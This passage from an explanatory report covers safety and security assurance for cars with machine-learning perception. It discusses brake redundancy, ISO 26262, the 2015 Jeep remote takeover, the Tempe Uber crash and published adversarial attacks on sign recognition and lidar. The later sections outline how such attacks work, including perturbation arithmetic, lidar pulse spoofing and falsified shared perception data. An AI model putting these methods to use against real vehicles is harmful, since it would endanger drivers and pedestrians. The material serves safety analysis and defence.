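# Safety and security assurance for connected vehicles with machine-learning perception

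## Fail-safe design, functional safety and vehicle cybersecurity

Safety assurance means showing, by argument and evidence, that a product is acceptably safe before people depend on it and for as long as they do. Carmakers applied it first to mechanical parts and later to electronics. Two newer features of cars make it harder. The first is learned perception, in which software trained on examples, usually a neural network, turns data from cameras, radar or lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) into a description of the scene, such as a lorry ahead or a cyclist to the right. The second is connectivity. A connected vehicle exchanges data with its manufacturer, the phone network and sometimes other vehicles, so someone far away may be able to change how it behaves.

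Engineers disagree about whether the safety argument for a vehicle with machine-learning perception should rest mainly on independent checks around the perception network, evidence about the network itself, or the vehicle's record on the road. They all start from an older way of thinking about safety, which an ordinary car's brakes illustrate well.

### The dual-circuit brake

In a fail-safe design, a part can fail with little or no harm because the designer foresaw the failure and planned what would happen next. In a hydraulic brake, the pedal moves a piston in the master cylinder, which pushes fluid down the brake lines to press the pads against a disc or drum at each wheel. Engineers know that if a line rusts through or a seal leaks, the pressure escapes and the pedal sinks without slowing the car. They therefore use two circuits, often with each serving a front wheel and the opposite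 rear wheel, so that a leak in one leaves the other working.

eCFR's *Standard No. 135; Light vehicle brake systems*, the US federal rule for cars and light trucks, defines a split service brake as two or more subsystems under a single control, built so that one failure in any of them does not impair the rest. Each subsystem must have its own compartment in the fluid reservoir. A red "Brake" warning lamp must light after a gross loss of fluid or pressure, which the manufacturer may detect by a low fluid level or by a pressure difference of 1.5 megapascals between the two circuits. The vehicle must also have a way to check the lamp, for instance by lighting it at every start.

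In the road test that follows, the car must stop from 100 km/h within 70 metres with everything intact. The testers then create a leak in one brake circuit, wait for the warning to light, and brake again, this time with a limit of 168 metres. The required average deceleration falls from about 5.5 to 2.3 metres per second squared, roughly two fifths of what is required of the intact car.

This works only if the possible failures are few and known, the two circuits fail independently, the failure produces a physical sign that a simple sensor can detect, and a driver is there to see the lamp and press the pedal harder. The rule explicitly exempts the structural failure of a housing that both subsystems share, since a cracked master cylinder could empty both circuits at once. Most arguments from redundancy have a similar exemption, whether or not it is written down.

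### How ISO 26262 carried the reasoning into electronics

Modern brakes also contain a computer. It prevents the wheels from locking, corrects skids, and can brake without the driver pressing the pedal. ISO 26262, the international standard for functional safety in road vehicles, covers hazards caused by malfunctions in electrical and electronic systems like this one.

The process begins with a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA). Becker, Arthur and Brewer (2018), in *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic, Conventional, Hydraulic Braking System*, carried one out for the US road safety agency NHTSA. They identified nine hazards at the level of the whole vehicle, among them loss of braking and braking that nobody had asked for, and drew up 201 driving situations in which to assess them. Analysts rate each case on three scales:

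- Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal ones).
- Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and measures how often a vehicle is in the situation, which is a different matter from how often the part fails.
- Controllability runs from C0 to C3, where C3 means that the people involved can hardly avoid the harm by reacting in time.

A lookup table converts the ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which sets how rigorous development must be. When all three classes are 1 or above, the level depends only on their sum: 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything lower is QM, for "quality management", and carries no ASIL requirements. Becker and colleagues considered a driver who brakes hard at medium speed in heavy traffic and gets no response. They rated this S3, E4 and C3, hence ASIL D. They also gave S3 and C3 to a failure of stability control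 during a high-speed evasive manoeuvre, but only E2 because drivers seldom meet that situation, so the result was ASIL B. The ratings are judgements, and Becker and colleagues report that the analysts never agreed whether controllability for unintended acceleration was C2 or C3, which moves the result by a whole level.

Each hazard then leads to a safety goal, such as preventing loss of braking, and each goal leads to detailed requirements. The NHTSA study produced 198 requirements. Many concern the safe state, the condition a system enters after a fault. Antilock control has a simple safe state, in which the system is off and the driver still has plain hydraulic brakes. The US rule also includes a test of this state, in which the vehicle must stop within 85 metres with its antilock system disconnected.

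Brakes as a whole have no safe "off" position while the car is moving. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three types of system by how they respond to a failure. Fail-safe systems go straight to standstill or another safe state, fail-degraded systems continue with reduced performance, and fail-operational systems continue at full performance on duplicate equipment. By these definitions, the dual-circuit brake is fail-degraded, although people commonly call all three types "fail-safe". The paper also points out that the controllability classes assume an attentive driver, so they don't apply directly to a vehicle that drives itself with no human ready to take over.

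#### What 10⁻⁸ failures an hour means

Chips and sensors wear out or break at random, and careful design can't prevent every failure, so ISO 26262 also sets numerical targets for hardware. Diagnostic coverage is the share of a part's dangerous failures that built-in checks catch. If a component would fail dangerously 1,000 times in a billion hours and its checks catch 99% of those failures, ten go undetected. For ASIL D, Texas Instruments (2020) lists targets of at least 99% on the metric for single faults that could cause harm directly and at least 90% on the metric for latent faults, which go unnoticed until a second fault occurs. In the brake example, a dead warning lamp is a latent fault, and lighting the lamp at every start is a diagnostic for it.

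The remaining failures must also stay under an overall rate. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) defines one "failure in time" (FIT) as one fault in 10⁹ hours and gives targets of 10 FIT (10⁻⁸ failures an hour) for ASIL D and 100 FIT for ASIL B and C. If the electronic control unit accounts for 3 of the 10 FIT allowed for ASIL D, the other components share the remaining 7. The chip maker Infineon reproduces the standard's figures under the heading of a "possible source" for deriving a target, although engineers often quote 10 FIT as a hard limit.

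If a car runs for 400 hours a year and its hardware only just meets the target failure rate, a driver has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of experiencing a dangerous failure in fifty years, or 20,000 hours, of driving. A fleet of a million such cars runs for 400 million hours a year and would have about four dangerous failures annually, while ten million cars would have forty. These figures cover a single safety goal, and the NHTSA study assigned ASIL D to three. Some of these failures will happen on empty streets and hurt nobody.

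The arithmetic assumes that failures are independent, as the example of the two brake circuits did. Where a design relies on redundant parts, combinations of faults matter, but *Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems with Dynamic Fault Trees* (2019) observes that most ISO 26262 analyses consider only single faults and pairs. The target also excludes software, since a coding error is present in every copy from the first day rather than arising at random over time. For software, the standard relies on process instead. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) lists written safety requirements, verification of each unit, and integration and testing of the whole, with the ASIL determining how rigorous these steps must be. An ASIL D rating on a braking computer therefore does not mean that its software has a measured failure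 rate of 10⁻⁸ an hour.

### From the camera to the brakes

In automatic emergency braking, cameras, radar and sometimes lidar record the surroundings many times a second. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, divide perception into low-level perception, which extracts edges, textures and basic shapes, and high-level perception, which combines them into recognised objects and an understanding of the scene. Neural networks commonly do much of this processing. The software then matches detections across sensors and over time, so that it can identify a shape in one image as a pedestrian and estimate the pedestrian's position and speed.

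A decision function then calculates the time to collision. If the pedestrian stands 30 metres ahead and the car is travelling at 50 km/h, this is about 2.2 seconds. When the time drops below a set threshold, the function sends a braking request. The brake controller compares the request with the driver's actions, and a pump in the brake modulator builds up pressure without the driver pressing the pedal.

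Becker and colleagues limited their analysis to that last step. They examined faults in the link that carries a request to the brake controller but assumed that the system sending it was working properly, which was sensible for a study of brakes. However, a brake built to ASIL D will carry out a mistaken request as reliably as a correct one, or wait for a request that never comes. The levels also differ along the chain. *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (Andreasyan, Struve and colleagues, 2026) describes vehicles that combine ASIL D braking and steering, ASIL B perception and QM infotainment on shared hardware, so designers must keep these functions strictly separate.

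### The vehicle's links and the 2015 Jeep hack

An attacker could also get into the vehicle's systems through any of its external connections. A telematics unit, essentially a built-in mobile phone, reports location and faults and may accept commands such as unlocking the doors. It connects to the manufacturer's servers, which also serve the owner's phone app. An update channel delivers new software over the air, which can include a new version of the perception network. Some vehicles also exchange short radio messages about position, speed and braking, which can warn a driver about a car hidden round a bend.

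In July 2015 the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took over a Jeep Cherokee from a laptop miles away while Andy Greenberg, a *Wired* journalist, was driving it on a highway near St. Louis. They entered through the infotainment unit, which accepted connections over the mobile network, and rewrote the software of a chip inside it so that they could send messages on the vehicle's internal network. Control units on that network acted on commands without verifying who had sent them. The researchers cut drive to the Jeep's wheels on the highway and later disabled its brakes at low speed. Within days of the *Wired* article, Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles in the United States to change their software.

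No part of the Jeep had broken. Its control units received well-formed messages and acted on them. The two brake circuits gave no protection because the same electronics control both. The 10⁻⁸ target did not cover this case either. It describes a few failures a year, scattered at random over the fleet, whereas the Jeep's weakness was present in every affected vehicle at once, and an attacker could have chosen when to exploit it. After 2015, security became a condition of safety in the sense that it was hard to defend a safety argument that assumed nobody would interfere.

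### Fault, functional insufficiency and attack

Imagine that a car with emergency braking approaches a pedestrian and does not brake. There are three quite different explanations.

A camera with a damaged circuit that keeps sending the same frozen image has a fault, the kind of problem ISO 26262 mainly addresses. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) cites a signal stuck within its valid range as one of the standard's typical sensor failures. Each value looks plausible by itself, but a check that compares successive images or a second sensor can find the fault.

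A camera and its software can work exactly as built and still miss a pedestrian who has the low sun behind them. This limit is called a functional insufficiency, and the low sun is the triggering condition that turns it into dangerous behaviour. ISO 21448 covers such cases under the name "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). Developers search for the limits and their triggers within the operational design domain (the roads, weather and speeds for which the system is meant), reduce the risk, and judge the remaining risk against an acceptance criterion, for example that the new system be at least as safe as the one it replaces.

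The two analyses can give different results for the same function. Abbaspour and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm examined a hands-off driving feature that might switch on where it should not. Their HARA rated it QM because the driver remains responsible for control. Their SOTIF analysis still found a hazard, with severity S2 and controllability C2, that arises when the perception system misclassifies an unsuitable road as suitable. They assumed that the remaining risk was too high and did not measure it, so the example only illustrates the method. It does show, however, that a function rated QM can still be hazardous.

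In an attack, someone who has entered the vehicle's network, as Miller and Valasek did, blocks the braking request. Statistics on worn-out parts or sunny evenings are little help in predicting how often this will happen, because an attacker looks for the weak spot and adapts to the defence. The causes can also combine, since an attacker may deliberately create a triggering condition.

Engineers bring all this evidence together in an assurance case, which is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe or secure. If it covers only safety, they call it a safety case. For the dual-circuit brake, they might claim that no single leak leaves the driver without brakes, argue this from the separation of the circuits, and cite the 168-metre test as evidence. A good case also records what would defeat the argument. For the brake, the obvious example is the shared housing. *The Impact of Operational-Data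 Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* summarises Assurance 2.0, an approach that makes such "defeaters" an explicit part of the argument.

Several ISO documents and UN regulations now cover different parts of this field. The ISO documents are voluntary in themselves, but the UN regulations bind manufacturers in countries that apply them. They do so through type approval, the official confirmation before sale that a vehicle type meets the rules. *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, from the British approval authority VCA, describes Regulations 155 and 156 as based on audits of the manufacturer's own processes.

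| Document | What it covers |
|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems |
| ISO 21448 (SOTIF) | Hazards from functional insufficiencies and foreseeable misuse, with no fault present |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Cybersecurity engineering for road vehicles |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety of AI elements, extending ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 |
| UN Regulation 155 | Vehicle cybersecurity and the manufacturer's cybersecurity management system |
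| UN Regulation 156 | Software updates and the manufacturer's update management system |
| UN Regulation 185 | Automated driving systems and the manufacturer's safety management system |

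## How learned perception departs from fail-safe design

The reasoning behind the dual-circuit brake rests on seven premises, most of which brake engineers never need to state. They can specify completely what the brake must do, and they can list the ways it can fail. Each type of failure has a fairly stable rate, duplicate parts fail independently, and failures become apparent in time. The system has a safe state to fall back on, and the part in use remains the one the authority approved. A neural network that recognises pedestrians and road signs puts all seven premises in doubt, though some of the reasons have little to do with neural networks.

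### Specification and failure modes

The US brake rule states its main requirement as a stopping distance from a given speed, but nobody can write an equivalent rule for detecting pedestrians. It would have to cover people in wheelchairs, under umbrellas and half hidden by a van, and describe them all in pixel values, the only input the network receives. Developers instead collect images, have people mark the pedestrians in them, and adjust the network's parameters until its output matches the marks. These examples largely replace a specification. *What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem et al., 2025) quotes the ISO/PAS 8800 definition of an AI model, which includes the condition that it works "without being completely defined by human knowledge".

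*Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*, by Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues, summarises an April 2024 seminar of safety and machine-learning experts and describes a "semantic gap". Engineers think about the task using concepts such as legs, prams and kerbs, but the network computes with numerical features that need not correspond to any of them. A dataset can contain 100,000 pedestrians without including one lying in the road, and the training process will not reveal the omission.

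Listing the failure modes is just as hard. A brake engineer can use physics to work out how a hydraulic line might fail, and a programmer can use logic to trace a wrong output to particular lines of code. According to Troubitsyna and colleagues, learned models are hard to explain in either way, and no theory yet describes how they work well enough for engineers to know what to test and control.

For neural networks, the nearest thing to a list of possible failures is a set of general weaknesses. Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) use five in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*: poor generalisation to unfamiliar scenes, heavy demand for computing power, lack of explainability, implausible outputs, and lack of robustness, meaning that small changes to the input can change the result. They attribute some weaknesses to "nurture", such as biased data or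 poor labels, which developers can often correct, and others to the "nature" of the networks, which are harder to remove. These weaknesses are less specific than a fault such as a leak in one hydraulic circuit, which a tester can create. An engineer cannot tell from "poor generalisation" which pedestrian the network will miss.

### Why average accuracy is not a failure rate

Suppose a detector misses a road sign in 5% of camera frames, and the car records ten frames before it passes the sign. If the misses are independent, the probability of missing it in all ten is 0.05¹⁰, or about 10⁻¹³. A car that passes 50 signs an hour would then overlook one about 5 × 10⁻¹² times an hour, far below even the 10⁻⁸ target for ASIL D hardware.

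Now suppose that one sign in 1,000 stands in glare from a low sun, and the detector misses it in every frame. The overall miss rate hardly changes:

0.999 × 5% + 0.001 × 100% = 5.095%

Yet the vehicle now misses one sign in 1,000 altogether, about ten billion times as often as first calculated. At 50 signs an hour, it misses one every 20 hours of driving.

Testers could easily overlook the problem in a large test. With 10,000 signs and ten frames of each, they would expect 5,000 missed frames without the glare and 5,095 with it, while chance typically moves the total by about 70. The average would probably look normal, but grouping the frames by sign would reveal about ten signs missed in all ten frames. If misses were independent, testers would expect no such signs. These figures assume that the test drives included a low sun.

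The independence assumption is a poor one for video, because successive frames show the same object in almost the same light and from almost the same angle, and the same network processes them all. *The missing link* (2021) develops a safety case for perception components that addresses this problem. The component processes one frame at a time, but the hazard usually comes from a sequence of errors. The safety case therefore breaks each dangerous sequence into patterns of single-frame errors and adds a "linking expression", which bounds the probability of the sequence using the probabilities of those patterns. The expression can differ between conditions. In one example, repeated errors in locating an oncoming vehicle produce a wrong estimate of its speed, and the automated car turns left in front of it. If rain or snow causes the errors, they are likely to occur together, and multiplying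 their separate probabilities would greatly underestimate the probability of the sequence.

Even a perfect treatment of sequences would not turn accuracy into a failure rate. Accuracy is the share of correct answers on a particular set of images. A failure rate per hour also depends on how often the vehicle meets each condition, how long the errors last and whether they matter. Someone who drives west every winter evening meets far more glare than the average driver, and a detector that misses a parked car across the street may do no harm. Brake seals also wear faster in some climates, but engineers know what causes the wear and can test the worst case. Troubitsyna and colleagues even call a "safety metric" for a machine-learning component a contradiction, because safety is a property of the whole system.

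### Duplicates, warning signs and safe states

A second copy of the same network protects against a computer failure but not against glare, because both copies normally produce the same miss from the same image. Two different networks may do better, but it is hard to know in advance by how much. If each misses 5% of frames, both miss the same 0.25% of frames when their errors are independent and the same 5% when their errors always coincide. The experts at the 2024 seminar left open how to identify common causes of failure in redundant machine-learning systems, and warned against claiming diversity without proof that the components are sufficiently dissimilar.

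Failures are also hard to notice. A leaking brake lowers the fluid level, but perception has no comparable warning sign. A system that misses a pedestrian reports an empty road, which is very often correct. *Failing to Learn* (2017) observed that developers tested object detectors mainly on recorded datasets, so errors on new data went undetected unless people labelled the data. The paper proposed comparing the detector's output on pairs of similar images, because an object detected in only one may have been missed in the other. This can catch intermittent misses, but not a road sign that glare hides in both images.

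According to *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (2021), a separate monitor that is simpler than the main perception channel can detect only a subset of that channel's errors. Designers also cannot rely on the network's own confidence alone, since Pavlitska and colleagues note that networks can assign high confidence to impossible results, such as pedestrians floating in mid-air.

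Unlike antilock control, perception also can't simply be switched off when it fails. Without it, a moving automated car can't detect its surroundings, so the designer has to provide a fallback, such as a controlled stop or a person ready to take over.

The last premise, that the part stays as approved, fails in two ways. The manufacturer can replace the network overnight with an update, and traffic can change while the network stays the same, for instance when a new kind of scooter becomes popular.

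### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo XC90, was driving itself at about 45 mph (72 km/h) with one operator on board. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

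| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
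| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer around |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Braking suppressed for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Alert sounds, gradual slowdown planned |

The operator took hold of the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h).

The sensors detected the pedestrian early and the system tracked her until the crash, so a score that counted only detections could have looked good. Perception failed at classification, because the system kept changing how it classified her and never identified her as a pedestrian.

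The path-prediction software then made the problem worse by discarding an object's earlier positions whenever its classification changed. It therefore treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects, several of them stationary. It also did not assign pedestrians outside a crosswalk the goal of crossing, although it could predict that they would cross from their movement if it had consistently classified them as pedestrians. Uber trained its human operators to expect jaywalkers, and the operators told investigators that they routinely encountered them.

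The emergency logic delayed the software's response for one second if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or increasing the braking faster than a set limit. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The software did not alert the operator when the delay began. After the delay, the car would brake to its limit only if this could still prevent the collision, not merely to make the impact less severe. A rough calculation from the NTSB's figures suggests that immediate braking at 7 metres per second squared, 1.2 seconds before impact, would have cut the impact speed from 63 to about 28 km/h. With Uber's limit on how quickly braking could increase, the car would still have been travelling at about 56 km/h.

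The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but this switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brake module had no way to prioritise competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked ideally.

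Only the operator was left to intervene, and she was streaming a television show on her phone. She had looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked down again about six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to detect Herzberg and begin to respond in time to prevent the crash.

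The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system. It said Uber contributed through inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and failure to address "automation complacency", the tendency of people to stop watching a system that rarely fails. It attributed all three to a poor safety culture. Uber's test group had no safety division or formal safety plan. It had removed the second operator from each car about five months before the crash, and supervisors rarely checked the video of the remaining operators. The NTSB also listed two other factors, Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

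Insurance Journal's *Uber Disabled Brake of Self-Driving Car in Arizona Fatal Crash* (2018) reported the NTSB's preliminary finding that the self-driving system was operating normally and had produced no fault messages. Uber's test fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times before the crash.

It is hard to say how much perception contributed to the crash. When Uber simulated the crash with software from September 2018, the simulated car identified Herzberg as a pedestrian when she was 88 metres away and braked in time. But Uber ran the simulation itself, and the newer software also predicted paths differently, so the result does not isolate the effect of better classification. Misclassification started the sequence of events, but a different rule for keeping an object's history or an attentive operator might have interrupted it.

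### How much of this is new?

The Tempe crash is evidence that some of the difficulty lies outside the neural networks. Engineers chose to discard the tracking history, delay the braking and leave jaywalking out of a pedestrian's possible goals. An ordinary hazard analysis, done well, could have led them to question each choice.

The safety researcher Philip Koopman has said that machine learning "breaks the Vee", the engineering process that pairs each level of specification with a level of testing. Nolte and colleagues, who work at TU Braunschweig and at companies including Mercedes-Benz, MAN and Infineon, respond that any automated vehicle breaks it, however the vehicle is programmed, because it has to drive in a world that its makers cannot fully foresee. They treat the opacity of neural networks, their sensitivity to small changes in the input and their dependence on datasets as a separate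 group of problems, specific to AI.

In one hypothetical case, a pedestrian is about to step out from between two parked cars. Analysts can identify the hazard, a collision, and set the goal of preventing it without knowing whether the car uses a neural network. They can then discover that the specification never mentioned hidden areas from which people might emerge. If the car uses machine learning, they would then require the training data to contain labelled examples of such areas.

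The example supports the claim that system-level hazard analysis still applies, and it also shows a limit of that analysis. A developer can check that the dataset contains the labelled areas, but this does not establish that the trained network responds to them correctly on the road. Nolte and colleagues acknowledge that more research is needed to connect safety goals for the vehicle with performance measures for its AI components.

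Five of the seven premises fail even without learned perception, either because the system uses software or because a computer is driving. Ordinary software also has no random failure rate, two copies of it share every coding error, and its wrong answers can look plausible. A self-driving car that used only handwritten rules would also have no safe "off" state at speed, and its manufacturer could update it just as easily. On these points, learned perception differs from ordinary software in degree, sometimes by a lot.

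Learned perception seems to differ in kind from handwritten software in its specification and failure modes. Handwritten software can also start from an incomplete specification, but its rules remain readable. After the crash, Uber's engineers could find the rule that discarded an object's history and replace it. If the classifier was a neural network, as such components usually are, no line of code made it label a woman with a bicycle a "vehicle" and then "other". Engineers could add similar examples to the training data and retrain the network, but this can change parameters throughout it, so they would have to test it again to learn what else had changed.

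This also makes differences of degree harder to manage. Reviewers can compare the designs of two handwritten programs and argue that they are unlikely to share a flaw. With two networks, reviewers mostly have to measure how often the errors coincide, and that measurement can easily miss the cases that matter, as the glare example shows.

The 2024 seminar did not settle the disagreement. One part of its report says that using AI in individual components should not radically change system safety engineering, although development and assurance processes need adjusting. Another says that learned models are limited, for now, to functions whose failure people are prepared to accept, because there is no theory of how the models work, and that developers should use such low-risk applications to learn more. By that standard, a learned model should not yet be used to detect pedestrians for a car with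 nobody ready to brake, unless something outside the model can make its failures acceptable.

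## Attacks on the perception of a connected vehicle

Glare can hide a road sign, and an attacker can try to hide one deliberately. An adversarial input is an input that someone has altered to cause a model to make a mistake. Attackers have four main ways to change what a vehicle perceives while it drives.

| Point of entry | Access needed | Knowledge needed |
|---|---|---|
| Objects in the scene | A spot on or beside the road, with no contact with the car | Usually a similar model on which to develop the attack |
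| Signals to a camera or lidar | Special equipment, usually with a clear line to the sensor | From very little to the sensor's scan timing |
| Perception shared between vehicles | Control of one vehicle in the scheme | Often the perception model, which that vehicle carries |
| The vehicle's own network | A way to run code on its computers | Weaknesses in its software and the format of its sensor data |

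An attacker can also act earlier, by planting altered images in the training data or malicious code in an update.

### Why a small change can alter the output

Imagine a very simple sign detector that receives an image of 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 255. It multiplies each brightness *x* by a weight *w*, adds up the results with a constant *b*, and reports a stop sign if the total is above zero:

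score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀₀₀₀x₁₀₀₀₀ + b

Suppose every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and a photograph of a stop sign scores 50. An attacker who knows the weights darkens each pixel with a positive weight by one level and brightens each pixel with a negative weight by one level. Nobody would notice the difference, but it lowers the score by 0.01 per pixel. Over 10,000 pixels, the score falls by 100 to −50, and the detector no longer reports a sign.

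Random noise of the same size barely changes the score, because about half the pixels raise it and half lower it. The typical change is 0.01 × √10,000, or 1. A detector can therefore pass a test with randomly noisy images and still fail against an attacker who chooses the noise. The attack's effect also depends on the number of pixels, and the same attack on a 100-pixel image would change the score by only 1.

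A sticker changes only a few pixels, but it can change each one a lot. If it changes 50 pixels (0.5% of the image) by 200 levels each, all in the harmful direction, it also lowers the score by 100.

Neural networks are nonlinear, but they often behave almost linearly when their input changes slightly. Pavlitska and colleagues suggest that their vulnerability to attack may come from linear decision boundaries in many dimensions, not just from poor training. If so, more data would not necessarily remove it. In a white-box attack, the attacker has a copy of the network and can calculate in which direction to change each pixel. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no copy but can develop the pattern on a similar public model and hope that it transfers. A printed pattern must also keep working as its size, angle and lighting change.

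### From sign stickers to commercial cars

From 2017 on, researchers showed that printed stickers and posters could make a detector miss a stop sign or report one that wasn't there. Most tested academic models. An early exception, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), reported that altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled a commercial car's sign recognition in real driving.

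*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, tested how widely such attacks work. The researchers reproduced three published methods for hiding signs and developed each on two public models, which gave six attacks. They then tried these on four popular cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. Two of the cars could recognise stop signs and three could recognise speed-limit signs, so there were 30 combinations of car, sign and attack. The researchers drove towards each altered sign three times, at 5 mph on the roof of a car park.

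The attack never worked in 28 of the 30 combinations and worked every time in the other two, which both targeted the same car's stop-sign function. The overall success rate was 6.67%, whereas the original papers reported an average of 51.6% for attacks on unfamiliar models.

Wang and colleagues think that one reason may be a design they call spatial memorization. In three of the four cars, the system remembered a sign that it had seen for one second, even after the researchers had hidden it for a minute, and forgot it only after passing its position. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect it. To make the car report a fake sign, one success is enough. If there are five such moments and an attack has a 50% chance at each, the probabilities are:

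- hiding a real sign: 0.5⁵ ≈ 3%
- showing a fake sign: 1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 97%

The white-box success rate of one hiding method fell from 56.8% to 6.6% with this kind of formula at simulated speeds of 25 to 35 mph. Another method's rate fell from 87.1% to 45.1% under the same conditions, which is still high.

The formula treats the chances as independent, which is as doubtful here as it was for glare. Memory also doesn't explain the pattern across the cars, since the one car without it resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign function and the car that failed had it. Differences between the manufacturers' networks probably matter too, but outsiders can't inspect the networks.

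The experiment used real cars but measured only whether the correct sign appeared on the driver's display, which it did more often than not. It did not show that the attacks caused a wrong manoeuvre.

Attackers can also alter a scene without leaving a visible sticker. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) describes an attack in which researchers used a mirror to reflect sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign, which a classifier then read as 80. Other researchers designed reflective patches that disturb sign recognition only when headlights shine on them at night. Many cameras record an image row by row, so flickering light can add stripes to the image that people at the roadside don't see. Most of these attacks affect how an object is classified, but a pattern resembling dirt on the road can shift the detected lane to the left, and an automatic lane-keeping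 system will follow the shifted lane.

### Lidar attacks on newer sensors

A lidar calculates distance from the time a light pulse takes to reach an object and return. For an object 30 metres away, this takes 200 nanoseconds. If an attacker's pulse arrives 100 nanoseconds after the lidar fires, the lidar records a point at 15 metres. Stronger pulses can also prevent the lidar from detecting the real echo.

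Early attacks that placed false points relied on lidars that fired with predictable timing. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) used a Velodyne sensor whose firing sequence was so consistent that an attacker could choose where false points would appear. Many newer lidars vary their timing at random, and some add a "fingerprint", thought to be a particular interval between two pulses, to distinguish their own light from other light. Manufacturers introduced both features to stop lidars from interfering with one another, but the features also hinder attackers.

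*On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) tested a roadside device that tracks the lidar on an approaching car and floods it with rapid pulses. This attack does not require knowing the sensor's timing, but in stationary tests it removed at most about 20% of the points from two fingerprinted sensors. When the researchers used partial knowledge of the scan timing to concentrate the pulses on the target, they removed 96% to 100%.

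In the driving tests, a person drove the car at up to 60 km/h on a closed road while a pedestrian stood beside the lane. The attack started from about 110 metres away. Against a newer sensor without fingerprinting, it hid the pedestrian from the detection software at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 metres away, which is roughly the braking distance at 60 km/h, excluding reaction time.

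The result for the fingerprinted sensor is harder to interpret because the software often missed the pedestrian even without an attack. The table compares the two conditions and counts an attack as successful if the software did not detect the pedestrian.

| Distance to pedestrian | Missed without attack | Missed under attack at 60 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 50–70 m | 0% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 30% | 100% |
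| 30–40 m | 47% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 51% | 50% |

The attack had a large effect at long range and no visible effect between 20 and 30 metres. Sato and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to their receiver, which sometimes failed to pick up the lidar's light, and expect better equipment to reduce it.

In these tests the software missed a pedestrian, but a human was driving. The researchers tested manoeuvres separately, using a small automated vehicle with an older lidar and the open-source driving software Autoware. Without an attack, the vehicle stopped 7 metres before an inflatable mock car. Under attack, it hit the mock car at speeds of up to 5 km/h. When the researchers created a ghost wall instead, the vehicle, travelling at up to 15 km/h, stopped in front of it. No single test combined a newer sensor, high speed and automated driving.

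Lidar attacks can also make a vehicle miscalculate its own position. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) reports the first real-world attack of this kind on a robot travelling a long distance. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) presents a stronger version but notes that it may have limited effect on newer sensors, because the attacker must know the scan pattern.

*PhantomLiDAR* (Jin, Jiang et al., 2025) attacks lidar with electromagnetic interference instead of light. The interference can affect the lidar's receiving circuit, its internal monitoring sensors and the parts that steer its beam, even if the device has passed strict compatibility tests.

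### False data in shared perception

Vehicles can share what they perceive so that each learns about objects hidden from its own sensors. They can exchange raw sensor data, intermediate outputs of their neural networks ("feature maps"), or lists of detected objects. A digital signature lets the receiver verify which vehicle sent a message and that nobody changed it on the way, but not that the content is true. An attacker who controls a legitimate participant can falsify the data before the vehicle signs it.

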